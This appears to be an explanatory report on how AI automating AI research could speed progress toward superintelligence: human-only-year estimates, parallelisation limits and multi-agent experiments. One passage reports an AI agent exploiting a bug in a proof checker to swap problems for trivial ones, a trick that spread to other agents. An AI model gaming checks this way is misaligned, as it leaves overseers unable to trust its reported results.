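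Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments weren't working. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team has stopped holding them. Researchers also use agents more to monitor training runs. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but agents weren't the only cause, because OpenAI also had far more compute than in 2025.

AI has taken over part of code review. An automated Claude reviewer reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code before the company merges it. Anthropic tested the reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chatbot website. At that rate, it is a useful second check but not a replacement for human reviewers.

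People still do most of the planning. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew the subject better. The sessions came from all sorts of users, not just AI researchers. At OpenAI, high-level planning makes up a minimal share of the text that coding agents produce. This is weak evidence that people do the planning, because a plan is much shorter than the code that carries it out and would be a small share of the text even if agents did all the planning.

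Anthropic has tested one kind of research judgement more directly. It found 129 moments in its researchers' sessions where the researcher took a detour that set the work back. It showed various Claude models the session up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another Claude model, which was also shown how the session turned out, compared each suggestion with the human's choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the comparisons, and the best model of April 2026 won 64%.

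Anthropic picked moments when people had gone wrong, so the 64% figure doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. On another 127 moments, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models did better only about 20% of the time. A researcher who always followed Claude's advice would therefore avoid some detours but also abandon many good ideas. The test does show improvement, and it uses real decisions of the kind that went badly in the shadow evaluations. But each decision is one step in a project that a person had already chosen. It is still mostly people who choose the project and decide, after several weeks, that it has failed.

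### What laboratories could publish

In a note for METR, two people who co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* say that AI companies released a lot of useful data over the previous six months. They think the most uncertain part of their model is the effect of better AI on the rate of algorithmic progress. Most of the published figures measure how much people use AI, which is only loosely related to that effect.

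In their paper, Cunningham and colleagues list the information they would most like companies to release, including the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside companies and how much compute they have used to train models since 2024. If AI were doubling the pace of research, algorithmic efficiency should eventually grow faster, whatever happens to the amount of code.

They also want to know how companies divide their research spending among human researchers, data, compute for experiments and compute for running AI workers. They found no public data on how much goes to running AI workers. If companies spend sensibly, that share indicates how much more research they expect from a little more AI labour.

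A third request is for direct measures of AI's contribution, such as the share of technical advances that AI produced. This would be much harder than counting lines of code, because someone has to decide what counts as an advance and who deserves the credit. But it would distinguish a company whose agents tidy up old software from one whose agents find better ways to train models. Without such data, Cunningham and colleagues had to base their rough estimate on reported gains in engineers' productivity. They estimated that each unit of AI capability adds about 9% to research productivity, below the 15% that a self-sustaining acceleration would need.

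Controlled experiments would be better still. A company could randomly give some teams more capable AI than others and compare their progress. It could also vary each team's labour and compute, which would help show whether extra workers can make up for a shortage of chips. Since this would be expensive with human researchers, Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI workers for the extra labour. The cheapest option on their list is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. The answers would be guesses, and METR's trial suggests they could be wrong, but managers already make such guesses whenever they set a budget.

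## How much research separates automated coding from superintelligence?

In April 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that human researchers working without AI would need more than a century to turn a superhuman coder into a superintelligence. Most of that time would go on the last step, from an AI that excels at AI research to one that excels at everything. The estimates are largely guesswork, and their ranges run from a few years to a million years.

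### Counting in human-only years

In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an AXRP podcast interview, Lifland explained human-only years by imagining a company that has just built a superhuman coder but is not allowed to use it for research. The staff can study the AI and try to improve it, but they must reach the next milestone themselves.

The staff and the stock of chips stay the same size. No new system may use more training compute than the automated coder did. Researchers may still experiment on AI systems or use them to generate training data, but AI can't help them choose experiments, write code or interpret results.

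No company would work under these rules, but they separate the amount of work from the speed of the workers. Improvements get harder to find, so comparing AI researchers in 2028 with human researchers in 2025 would confuse how fast each group works with how hard its problems are. Measuring the work in human-only years compares both groups on the same problems, which is why Lifland thinks it is legitimate to divide the human time by AI's speed-up.

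Kokotajlo and Lifland also collected estimates from professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch. Four gave estimates for the first step and three for the second.

| Step | Kokotajlo and Lifland, human-only years (80% interval) | FutureSearch (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC) to superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | 15% chance of 0; otherwise 4 (1.5 to 10) | 0.55 calendar years, with AI help (0 to 2.1) |
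| SAR to superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | 19 (2.3 to 380) | 11.5 human-only years, if the SAR arrives in 2027 (1.75 to 27) |
| SIAR to superintelligence (ASI) | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | No estimate |

The two figures for reaching a SAR aren't comparable, because only FutureSearch's includes help from AI. Both figures for the step to a SIAR are in human-only years. FutureSearch's median is about 40% lower than Kokotajlo and Lifland's, and its upper end is 27 years rather than 380. But the FutureSearch forecasters expected this step to take about a year of real time, compared with 0.3 years for Kokotajlo and Lifland. They evidently thought that less work remained but that AI would speed it up much less.

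### What a superhuman coder might still lack

Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman AI researcher or very close to one. The only work left would then be to test the AI and put it to use. People are bad at guessing which skills will be hard for AI, and an AI might gain research skill along with the skills that large coding projects demand. A great engineer and a great scientist may use much the same skills to make plans and notice when they are stuck, and differ mainly in what they know. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested give some reason for doubt, since they did all the engineering on two research projects but stuck with plans that weren't working. Those agents were far short of a superhuman coder, though, and a more capable agent might not have the same weakness.

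Kokotajlo and Lifland assign a further 25% probability to the case where the coder lacks some skills because it never practised them, but could learn them with no more compute than its original training took. Engineers would then have to design, build and test new training environments for research skills. The estimate for this work is 2 human-only years, with an 80% interval from 1 to 4.

Research is hard to grade, but Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that so is a lot of coding. Nobody has an answer key for whether code is clean and secure and does what the scientist in charge intended, but a company with a superhuman coder must have found some way to train for these qualities. They suggest the same methods might work for research "with a bit of extra tinkering".

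Another 30% covers the case where training requires new environments that need far more compute. A coder might learn from medium-sized projects that take months of its own working time, while a researcher might have to practise running large teams on projects that take years. A company with a fixed stock of chips doesn't have enough compute for the extra practice, so its researchers must first make training more efficient. If efficiency triples every year, they need about two years if the training would take ten times the compute used for the coder, and about four if it would take a hundred times. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that this case would take roughly 5 human-only years, with an interval from 2 to 15.

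The last 30% is for an unsolved scientific problem. The main example is data efficiency, or how much an AI can learn from a small number of examples. This matters because scientists work where there are few examples, while engineers can often rely on what many people have done before. If data efficiency depends on the model's structure and learning algorithm, practice in better environments won't supply it, and somebody will have to invent a better method. The estimate is again about 5 years, with the same interval of 2 to 15 years.

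Kokotajlo and Lifland think a problem like this would take years but not decades, because researchers solved many similar problems in the past decade. They point to game-playing AI, which went from AlphaGo to the much more data-efficient EfficientZero in about ten years. But those researchers had more chips and more colleagues every year, so their record is a poor guide to how long a fixed staff with fixed hardware would take.

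Their other argument is that most obstacles big enough to rule out a SAR in 2027 would also have ruled out a superhuman coder in 2027. This relies on the forecast's assumption that the coder arrives in March 2027. Lifland told AXRP that if automated coding comes soon, it probably took relatively little compute and algorithmic progress, and the later steps probably will too. A coder that arrived in 2032 would suggest that all of these estimates should go up.

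The scientific problem could also be deeper than data efficiency. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, discusses a hypothesized "abstraction barrier": AI trained on human writing can recombine human concepts but can't form new ones. The report considers it very unlikely that a modern model trained only on the science known before Newton, without calculus or the idea of universal gravitation, could reason its way to general relativity. If this is right, part of the remaining work is to build AI that forms concepts from raw observations and checks them against the physical world, and the speed of physical experiments could limit progress. The Newton example is only a thought experiment, but researchers could test a version of it by training a model on old texts and checking whether it makes later discoveries.

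Kokotajlo and Lifland combined the cases where something is missing into one smooth distribution, with a median of 4 years and a 10% chance of more than 10. This slightly understates the slow cases, which together would give somewhat more than a 10% chance of exceeding 10 years. In a later passage, they give the 90th percentile as 20 years instead of 10.

### How five years become nineteen

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate the step from SAR to SIAR by extrapolating from an earlier stretch of progress, rather than by asking what the AI would be missing. That stretch starts when AI matches the median researcher at the leading company. They expect AI to reach that level shortly before the superhuman coder arrives, and guess that by then the field will have accumulated about 10 years' worth of research at the 2025 rate.

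They estimate that humans would need 5 more years to get from there to a SAR. This is the 4 years from coder to SAR plus a little for the time before the coder. Total research therefore grows from 10 years to 15, a factor of 1.5, or about 0.58 doublings.

A SIAR is by definition twice as far above the best researcher as the best researcher is above the median, on a logarithmic scale. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that every doubling of total research multiplies the value of an AI's labour by the same amount. Twice the distance then takes twice as many doublings, or about 1.17, and total research must grow from 15 years to about 34. Subtracting the 15 years already done leaves the answer:

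15 × 2^(2 × log₂(15/10)) − 15 ≈ 19

Doubling the number of doublings is the same as squaring the growth factor, so the calculation is 15 × 1.5² − 15. Squaring makes the result very sensitive to the 5-year input. If humans needed 10 years to get from the median researcher to a SAR, total research would double from 10 to 20 years, and would then have to quadruple from 20 to 80. Doubling the input would therefore more than triple the time from SAR to SIAR, from 18.75 years to 60.

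The table below applies the same formula to a range of inputs. The last column uses the authors' median assumption about the final step to superintelligence.

| Median researcher to SAR (years) | SAR to SIAR (years) | SIAR to ASI (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 4 |
| 5 | 19 | 80 |
| 10 | 60 | 560 |
| 25 | 394 | about 18,000 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland gave the first of these quantities an 80% interval from 1 to 25 years, and the table shows that this alone produces nearly all of their published interval of 2.3 to 380 years for reaching a SIAR. They held the rest of the calculation fixed. For instance, they treated a quick estimate of 10 years of accumulated research as exact "for simplicity". If that figure were 20 years, with the same 5 years to a SAR, the answer would fall from 19 years to 14. They also assumed that returns to research stay constant, although they expect them to decline.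 The real uncertainty is therefore wider than their published interval.

Based on a survey of researchers, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that going from the median researcher to a SAR would speed up research about fivefold. Their choice of 5 years therefore implies that 50% more research, on the same chips, would make AI researchers about five times as productive. They acknowledge that this is at the high end of Davidson's estimates of the returns to research. The ten-year version is closer to his best guess from 2022, so a reader who trusts Davidson's figure would start from 60 years instead of 19.

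### From AI research to everything else

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate the last step, from SIAR to superintelligence, in multiples of the previous step, from SAR to SIAR. A superintelligence must be far better than the best AI researcher in the whole field, where the median researcher is weaker than at a leading company and the gap between the median and the best is wider. They count this extra distance as slightly less than one SAR-to-SIAR jump, and add about half a jump for extending that ability to every other cognitive task. Their median estimate for the total is 1.5 jumps, with an 80% interval from 0.3 to 7.5.

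In the median case, the jump from SAR to SIAR multiplied total research by 2.25. One and a half such jumps multiply it by 2.25^1.5, or about 3.4, which takes it from 34 years to 114, an increase of 80 years. The published figure of 95 is the median of a simulation that draws the inputs at random, which can differ from the result of putting each input's median into the formula.

The 114 years of work by an unchanging staff equal between seven and eight times all the research done up to the SAR. This multiple may be easier to picture than a century of work, since fields of science often grow by that much. It is still a guess whether that much research would be enough.

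The upper end of a million years comes from multiplying unfavourable inputs. If the first stretch takes 25 years and superintelligence needs three jumps, the formula gives nearly 800,000 years. Kokotajlo and Lifland think their upper end is probably too high, but say that software progress could conceivably slow that much if training compute never grew.

The allowance for all other cognitive tasks is only half a jump because Kokotajlo and Lifland expect an AI that is extremely good at AI research to carry many of its skills over to other work, especially if it trains in environments designed to teach general skills. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, a critique of AI 2027, questions this. Today's AI is very uneven, and can beat the average radiologist at many image-analysis tasks without being able to do a radiologist's job. Lifland answered that large coding projects already demand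 judgement that current AI lacks, such as noticing when an approach is failing, and that this judgement will be useful everywhere. If he is wrong, it will take more work to make AI good at all of AI research, and more work after that to make it good at everything else.

Some of that work may not be possible inside an AI company. Second Thoughts gives the example of Waymo, whose self-driving car project goes back about 20 years. When Waymo rented a car park in San Francisco for idle cars, the cars honked at each other at night, which nobody had foreseen. An AI meant to surpass the best business strategist may likewise need to see how its strategies turn out. Kokotajlo and Lifland's calculation does not separately account for such trials. But a very capable AI might learn a lot from records of what people have already tried, so it is hard to say how many new trials it would need.

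### Why use such uncertain numbers?

Lifland considers the estimates of human-only years the method's biggest weakness. To estimate the speed-ups from AI, he and Kokotajlo could survey researchers about how their work would change with less compute or better colleagues. But he told AXRP that it is hard to know how to ask anyone about human-only years. Kokotajlo had some ideas for the early steps, and Lifland extrapolated roughly from those to the later ones.

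No one can check the totals against a list of the discoveries that superintelligence requires, either. Genewein and colleagues come closest to providing one. They write that today's AI lacks the ability to learn continually from experience, work with practically unlimited context, and make sound decisions in changing environments. But these are requirements for an AI as capable as an ordinary person, which is far below a SIAR. They say that major departures from the current approach are nearly impossible to predict.

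Second Thoughts adds that surprises usually make a project longer. People underestimate how long their plans will take even when they know about this tendency, and engineers often have to redesign a large computer system each time it grows a hundredfold. A surprise could also shorten the project, for example if the first superhuman coder turned out to be a SAR already. Kokotajlo and Lifland's long upper tails allow for some delay, but their medians, which most readers remember, assume fairly smooth progress.

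Kokotajlo and Lifland defend their approach by arguing that there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively, so any forecast of takeoff has to rely on judgement. They also see estimates for particular abilities as a complement to economic models that extrapolate past trends, which could miss a jump to a new kind of ability. This is a fair reply to anyone who wants a forecast without guesses, because someone who expects takeoff to last decades also has to assume how much work remains, and usually does so less openly. But it doesn't show that 19 years is a better guess than 60. Their newer model drops human-only years and instead estimates the relationship between research effort and software efficiency from past AI progress.

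### Other ways to measure the distance

Other forecasters measure progress in years at the recent pace, or in multiples of effective compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland cite work by Davidson that estimated a 50% chance that three years of normal AI progress would fit into the year after full automation of AI research. By his figures, three years of progress is roughly a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in effective compute. The estimate covers how far AI might advance in that year, but it doesn't establish whether that would be enough to reach superintelligence.

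Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. They multiply three yearly gains: chips give 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, spending on them grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become three times as efficient. The product is about 11, which they round down to ten. At that pace, effective compute grows 1,000-fold in three years. With a fixed stock of chips, only the threefold gain from algorithms would remain, and the same growth would take more than six years. It would take three years at Epoch AI's higher best guess of tenfold software progress a year.

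A human-only year represents even less progress, because recent software progress came from companies that kept adding staff and chips for experiments. Lifland's rough recollection is that Anthropic has been at least tripling its research staff every year. This growth is one reason a century of human-only research is closer to a few years of progress at the recent pace than it sounds, though nobody has published a reliable conversion between the two.

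Effective compute may also fail as a measure over this distance. Researchers usually measure it by how much less compute a new method needs to match an old AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland want to measure how much more compute an old method would need to match a new AI, which could be a vastly larger factor. They argue that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years without ever playing as well as the best chess programs. If today's methods could never reach some abilities at any scale, no factor of effective compute describes the distance to an AI that has them.

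Genewein and colleagues don't estimate how much research it would take to reach superintelligence. They start from a less capable AI than AI 2027 does, one with roughly the abilities of the median person, and they define superintelligence more demandingly. It must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and take at most a tenth of the time. They describe four routes, which could all happen at once: more compute and data, new kinds of algorithm, large groups of AI systems working together, and AI that improves AI.

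The group route is a serious objection to measuring research in human-only years. Kokotajlo and Lifland define their later milestones by how far each AI's skill exceeds that of the best humans. But if millions of human-level AI systems could together outperform any human organisation, a company might reach superintelligence with very little research into making each one smarter. It would mostly need compute and a good way to organise them. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how many kinds of problem such groups could handle. Today's groups of AI systems gain mostly from working in parallel, while human organisations also gain from members who know different things.

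They also list obstacles that could slow each route, including shortages of data, money and energy, and suggest how each might be overcome. Data shortages, for example, might matter less if AI can generate good training material by practising in simulations. They don't say how much any obstacle would add to the total.

One of these obstacles, the difficulty of evaluating AI that is better than people, could add work that Kokotajlo and Lifland don't count separately in their figures. In a case study that Genewein and colleagues describe, a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it swap a problem for a trivial one, and the trick soon spread to others. Human mathematicians could still recognise these proofs as worthless. But on the way from a SAR to a SIAR, the people checking the research would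 be less skilled than the AI that produced it, and a company would have to find some other way to tell a real improvement from a trick.

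## Are more researchers worth as much as faster ones?

Thirty workers rarely achieve as much as one worker who is thirty times faster, because they repeat each other's work and wait for each other's results. A takeoff would greatly increase both the speed and the number of researchers, so forecasters need to know how much the additional researchers would contribute.

### From chips to workers

In AI 2027, the leading company has computing power equal to 10 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and uses 5% of it to run AI researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that this would run 200,000 copies of the AI, each writing about 400 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. They treat these copies as equivalent to 50,000 agents that each finish tasks 30 times faster than the best human. This works out at four copies per agent. An agent may use several copies at once, for example by having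 them all attempt a problem and keeping the best attempt.

The 50,000 agents outnumber a human research staff of about 1,700 by 30 to 1. If adding workers helped as much as speeding them up, the agents would be worth 1.5 million of the best human researchers.

The company could also run fewer copies at higher speed, or more copies at lower speed. To write one token, a chip has to read the whole model from memory, along with working notes for every copy it is serving. Copies served together can share each reading of the model, but reading the additional notes slows every copy down.

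Dean calculated two extremes for how a leading company could run a model with 10 trillion parameters on 1,000 of the specialised chips he expected it to have in 2027. At one extreme, each chip runs 440 copies. The model takes up 5 terabytes of the chip's memory, and the notes for the copies take up another 11. The chip reads 720 terabytes a second, so it can read all 16 about 45 times a second, and the company gets 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each. At the other extreme, the company spreads the model across each group of ten chips and runs only ten copies per group, which gives it 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each.

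The second option is 30 times faster but has 440 times fewer copies, so total output falls from about 20 million tokens a second to 1.35 million. Spreading the model across even more chips would eventually stop helping, because the chips would spend too long sending data to each other. Dean guessed that the company would choose something in between. In his forecast, the company starts 2027 with 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second and ends the year with 600,000 at 430, because by then it has more chips and smaller models. He expected a slight shift towards speed in 2028, partly because each extra copy would add less.

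### Why extra workers add less

Workers can duplicate each other's efforts even when they share notes. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a run in which four AI agents worked on libexpat, a program that reads XML files. Two of them independently chose the same next change because one had checked the shared log only at the start of its session, before the other submitted anything. That agent then posted a note claiming that line of work so that its teammates would avoid it, but the two overlapped again because the note could help only if the other agent went back and read it.

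Some steps also have to wait for others. In the optimiser example, nobody could sensibly plan the larger comparisons before the first result came in. A researcher who works 30 times faster can read that result and plan the next test in a thirtieth of the time. Thirty researchers working at ordinary speed might make a better plan than one would, but probably not much sooner. They also need time to follow each other's work and combine it.

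Economists often summarise these losses in a single exponent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses this equation for technological progress:

growth rate of *A* = α × *S*^λ × *A*^(−β)

Here *A* is the level of technology, *S* is the number of researchers, and α is a constant for how productive research is overall. The exponent β sets how quickly progress gets harder as technology advances. The exponent λ is the parallelisation penalty, and *n* times as many researchers produce *n*^λ times as much progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress, and if λ is 0, it makes no difference.

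This penalty doesn't apply to speed, so a staff that works 30 times faster counts 30 times as much. The table compares this with having 30 times as many workers.

| λ | 30 times the speed | 30 times the workers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30 | 2.8 | 83 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 5.5 | 164 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 10.8 | 324 |
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 900 |

With λ = 0.5, a company would need 900 times as many workers to match a 30-fold increase in its workers' speed. The AI Futures Project's newer model applies this kind of penalty to coding labour. In the older forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that 30 times as many workers would make research about 3 times faster (90% interval 1.5 to 6), which corresponds to a λ of about 0.32. But they assumed these workers would be short of computing power for experiments, so λ for labour alone should be higher.

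The value of λ also affects how the company should use its chips. Of Dean's two extremes, the fast one is better than the one with more copies only if λ is below about 0.56. An intermediate setup can beat both. If each model stays spread across ten chips but serves 200 copies, Dean's method gives 20,000 copies at 720 tokens a second. With λ = 0.5, that is worth more than twice as much as the fast extreme and more than three times as much as the other.

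### Is there a limit to how many workers can help?

The λ rule implies that a company can make research go as fast as it likes by hiring enough people. With λ = 0.5, a million times as many researchers always make a thousand times as much progress. Trammell (2026), head of economics at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this is implausible. His objection applies to most standard models of takeoff.

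He starts from a difference between goods and ideas. A company that doubles all its workers, machines and land can make at least twice as many goods, because it can do everything twice. But two research teams that do the same work produce one idea twice, and the second copy is almost worthless. More researchers help only if someone can divide the research into different useful tasks and combine the results.

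Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, and better robots might let them rebuild the factory more quickly. Until someone builds those tools, adding engineers beyond a certain number won't help.

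He calls such tools "parallelization technology", which includes anything that helps people or AI systems divide research, coordinate it and combine the results, such as Anthropic's software for running teams of agents. In his model, the amount of research that gets done depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the technology for using them all at once. He thinks researchers have usually been scarcer. That could change if AI multiplies the number of researchers much faster than anyone improves the tools for organising them.

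Researchers have to use earlier results to decide what to try next, because no company could have enough chips to try everything at once. Trammell points out that if each parameter of a 10-trillion-parameter model were just a single bit, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models, far too many even to store.

He distinguishes three cases. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the supply of research inputs, the standard models' conclusions hold. If it improves more slowly, but still faster than technology in general, there is still an intelligence explosion, but a slower one. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

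In the earlier example, a company's AI did all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and each doubling of algorithmic efficiency took 1.5 times as much work as the last. The first three doublings took 6, 4.5 and 3.4 months, assuming the company could use every extra AI researcher its chips could run. If it instead starts with as many researchers as it can use, and that limit grows only 1.75-fold with each doubling, the second and third doublings take 5.1 and 4.4 months. If the limit grows 1.5-fold, every doubling takes six months, however many more researchers the chips could run.

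Past data on algorithmic progress can't settle which case applies. Forecasters often compare how fast algorithms have improved with how fast research inputs have grown. If algorithms have improved more slowly, Trammell's model rules out an explosion on a fixed stock of chips. If they have improved faster, the outcome in his model also depends on how quickly parallelization technology will improve, which hardly anyone has studied.

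Trammell accepts several reasons why the limit on how many researchers a project can use might be much higher for AI workers than for people. New copies can start with the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the same background information, so they don't need years of education. They can also share code and experiment logs directly. He therefore thinks the switch to AI workers could cause a large one-time jump in the limit. That might be enough for a takeoff, which only has to continue until superintelligence, but he doesn't estimate the size of the jump.

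AI could also speed up research without adding workers. Each copy could become more capable and develop better research taste much faster than people can. AI workers also presumably won't leave to start rival companies, and some economic models suggest their staying would help a great deal. Kokotajlo and Lifland likewise expect sharply diminishing returns unless AI gets better at choosing experiments, so their later milestones depend heavily on research taste. Trammell's objection is a bigger problem for models in which most of the acceleration comes from adding copies.

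### What happens when AI teams get bigger

Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem and time limit. The problem could be making NanoGPT, a small language model, cheaper to train. Nobody seems to have published a large-scale version of this experiment, but researchers have tried small teams on similar problems.

*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) reports that four agents working in parallel did no better than one on nanochat-autoresearch, a task based on AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's software for letting an agent run experiments on a small language model. Using four agents helped on the study's other three tasks, including a programming-contest problem where it raised the average best score by 21%.

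*AutoScientists* (2026) reported more success on a similar task. Its agents organised themselves into three teams, which worked on the model's structure, its optimiser and its training schedule. They found seven improvements in 93 experiments, while a single agent found none in 100. The teams ran slightly fewer experiments, so they probably did better because they chose more varied ones. But their best model had only about 0.5% less prediction error than the single agent's, and one of the seven "improvements" just recalibrated the starting model's score to allow for random noise.

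For larger numbers of agents, the most detailed evidence comes from Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*. They gave agents 12 tasks, such as writing faster chip code, proving theorems and finding ways to attack a web browser. Each agent worked for 12 hours, and an automatic scorer could check every attempt. When the agents worked separately and only the best result counted, 20 agents achieved between 60% and 94% of the improvement that about 100 achieved.

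Simple statistics explain most of this. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of a large number *N* of separate attempts averages about

μ + σ√(2 ln *N*)

The square root of a logarithm grows very slowly. On average, the best of 10 attempts is about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2.

Putting all the agents in one team didn't solve the problem, since a team of 100 scored worse than a team of 64 on the four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried it. The best arrangement they tested on most of these tasks was ten separate teams of ten. It beat the team of 100 on all four by 8% to 30%, and beat 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. Agents in a small team learn from each other, while the separate teams still try different approaches. Organising the same 100 agents differently was enough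 to improve their results, which is a small example of what Trammell means by better parallelization technology.

Other kinds of work can use larger groups. *Agensh* (2026) had agents recreate existing software, including pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats. In six hours, one agent's version passed 34% of the tests. With 128 agents the pass rate rose to 51%, but with 1,024 it reached only 55%. Software like this is probably easier to divide than research, because it has many separate parts and the agents know what the finished program should do.

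None of these results gives a value for λ, because scores don't measure the rate of progress. The last few points on a test are usually the hardest to gain even for a single agent, and Trammell warns that an experiment has to separate this effect from the losses caused by working in parallel. Measuring how long groups of different sizes take to reach the same score would help. *ENPIRE* (2026) did something similar with agents that train robots and found that adding more agent-robot pairs greatly shortened the time to find a good method.

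But each of those agents had its own robot. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) likewise gave each of eight AI workers its own chip, and together they could run about eight times as many experiments as one worker. An AI company with a fixed stock of chips would have to divide them among more workers, so experiments like these probably overstate how much the extra labour would help.

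Wang and colleagues also found a case where adding workers helped more than adding working time. On a task about classifying the points in a network, a single agent's average score was 52.0 after six hours and 52.7 after twelve, while two agents working together for six hours raised the average by 5.4 points. An agent that runs out of good ideas will just get stuck sooner if it works twice as fast. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested also finished early without changing their plans. The λ rule assumes that a worker can always use extra speed, which may be true of a superhuman AI researcher but isn't always true of today's agents.

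Researchers disagree about how to organise a team of agents. Wang and colleagues found that teams generally did worse when one agent managed the others. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), however, agents with specialised roles and shared experience wrote chip code that ran in 2% to 28% less time than code from agents working independently. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (2026) suggests that helpers under a main agent are better for broad searches, and teams of specialists are better for deeper changes to an algorithm. If that is right, a company will need to learn how to organise each kind of research. What it learns from a team of ten may not apply to 50,000 agents.

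### Copies that think alike

In *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay on Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that AI will improve itself but won't cause a fast takeoff. A fast takeoff would require each generation of AI to improve the next by more than the last one did, without losing much to friction. Lambert expects more repetition and waste as companies add agents, so that progress looks more linear than exponential.

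Part of his argument is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If workers can't divide up 10% of a job, even an unlimited number of them can't finish it more than ten times faster. Thirty workers could finish it at most 7.7 times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that this applies to a fixed list of tasks, while better researchers can choose a better list. Even if half of research never got faster, an AI that chose much more valuable experiments could more than double the pace of progress. This is a good reply for AI with excellent taste, but it doesn't show that running more copies of a mediocre researcher would help much.

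Lambert also thinks human supervision will limit how many agents a company can use. A researcher can benefit a lot from three or four agents. Some can manage 30 or 40, but few people could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks every day. AI managers could remove this limit, though Lambert expects them to run into the same difficulty soon.

Another problem he raises is that similar models tend to come up with similar solutions, which better managers wouldn't fix. Wang and colleagues found a sign of this in GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored well but varied little between attempts, so running it again added little. On four of eight tasks, teams of a much smaller model beat five GPT-5.6 Sol agents at the same cost.

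Copies can also share blind spots. In *Athanor* (2026), four agents turned a small, partly trained language model into a general assistant in 104 hours, for about $12,000. Their version scored slightly higher than the one the model's developer had released, 67.3 against 66.5 on the main set of tests. But the agents settled on one recipe early, and they checked the format of their training data but rarely its correctness. A fifth copy would probably not have helped, since it would likely have skipped the same check. The survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) warns that agents may reinforce each other's misconceptions, and recommends separate roles and explicit checks.

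Kokotajlo and Lifland allow for a lack of diversity among AIs in their forecast. Their superhuman coders must have enough varied expertise to match top engineers in different specialities, but they could still all overlook the same thing, so the forecast multiplies the speed of research by between 0.8 and 1. For superhuman AI researchers, they use a range of about 0.28 to 0.95, which they call a wild guess. A lack of diversity might therefore make research almost four times slower or hardly affect it.

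Trammell agrees that today's AI workers are much less diverse than an equal number of people. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr did, because Bohr thought differently. But developers can change an AI far more easily than anyone can change a human brain, and he expects that further training could eventually make AI teams more diverse than human ones. Giving copies different roles is a simpler way to add diversity, but it may not be enough, because an agent that checks the data and one that prepares it will still make the same mistakes if they learned them in the same training.

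## How much faster would automated labour make research?

A superhuman coder would code about 100 times faster than a company's human staff, but Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that it would make research as a whole only about 5 times faster. They put the research speedup at 25 times for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), 250 times for a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) and 2,000 times for superintelligence. With these speedups, more than a century of human-only research would fit into about a year. The numbers come from the forecasters' own guesses and from four informal surveys with between 5 and 185 respondents.

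### From 100 to 5

The figure of 100 is a round guess. A superhuman coder finishes coding tasks 30 times faster by definition, and Kokotajlo and Lifland raise this to 100 because there would be many more coders, all as good as the best human. If saving time were the only benefit, coding would have to take up about 81% of a project's length for coding 100 times faster to make the whole project 5 times faster. They instead make their estimate by listing the ways a company with almost unlimited coding labour could get more research out of the same chips, and guessing how much each would help.

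| Change | Effect on the pace of research |
|---|---|
| Concentrating chips on the best project | 1.5 to 3 times |
| Running smaller experiments where possible | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Wasting less compute | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Running fancier experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 times |
| Less diversity among the workers | 0.8 to 1 times |
| All five combined | 5.8 times (90% interval 3.4 to 10) |

The first change has the largest effect. Suppose a company's most valuable project gets 20% of its compute. Giving that project all the compute today might make it only 1.5 times faster, because the chips would be idle while people wrote the next piece of code. If writing code took almost no time, the project could run about 5 times faster. The company as a whole would gain less, because its other teams would have to stop in the meantime.

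The second change includes moving into research that needs little compute, such as building complicated scaffolds. Catching bugs before a run starts and stopping runs early would waste less compute. A more elaborate experiment might test several variables at once, or rule out more alternative explanations for a result.

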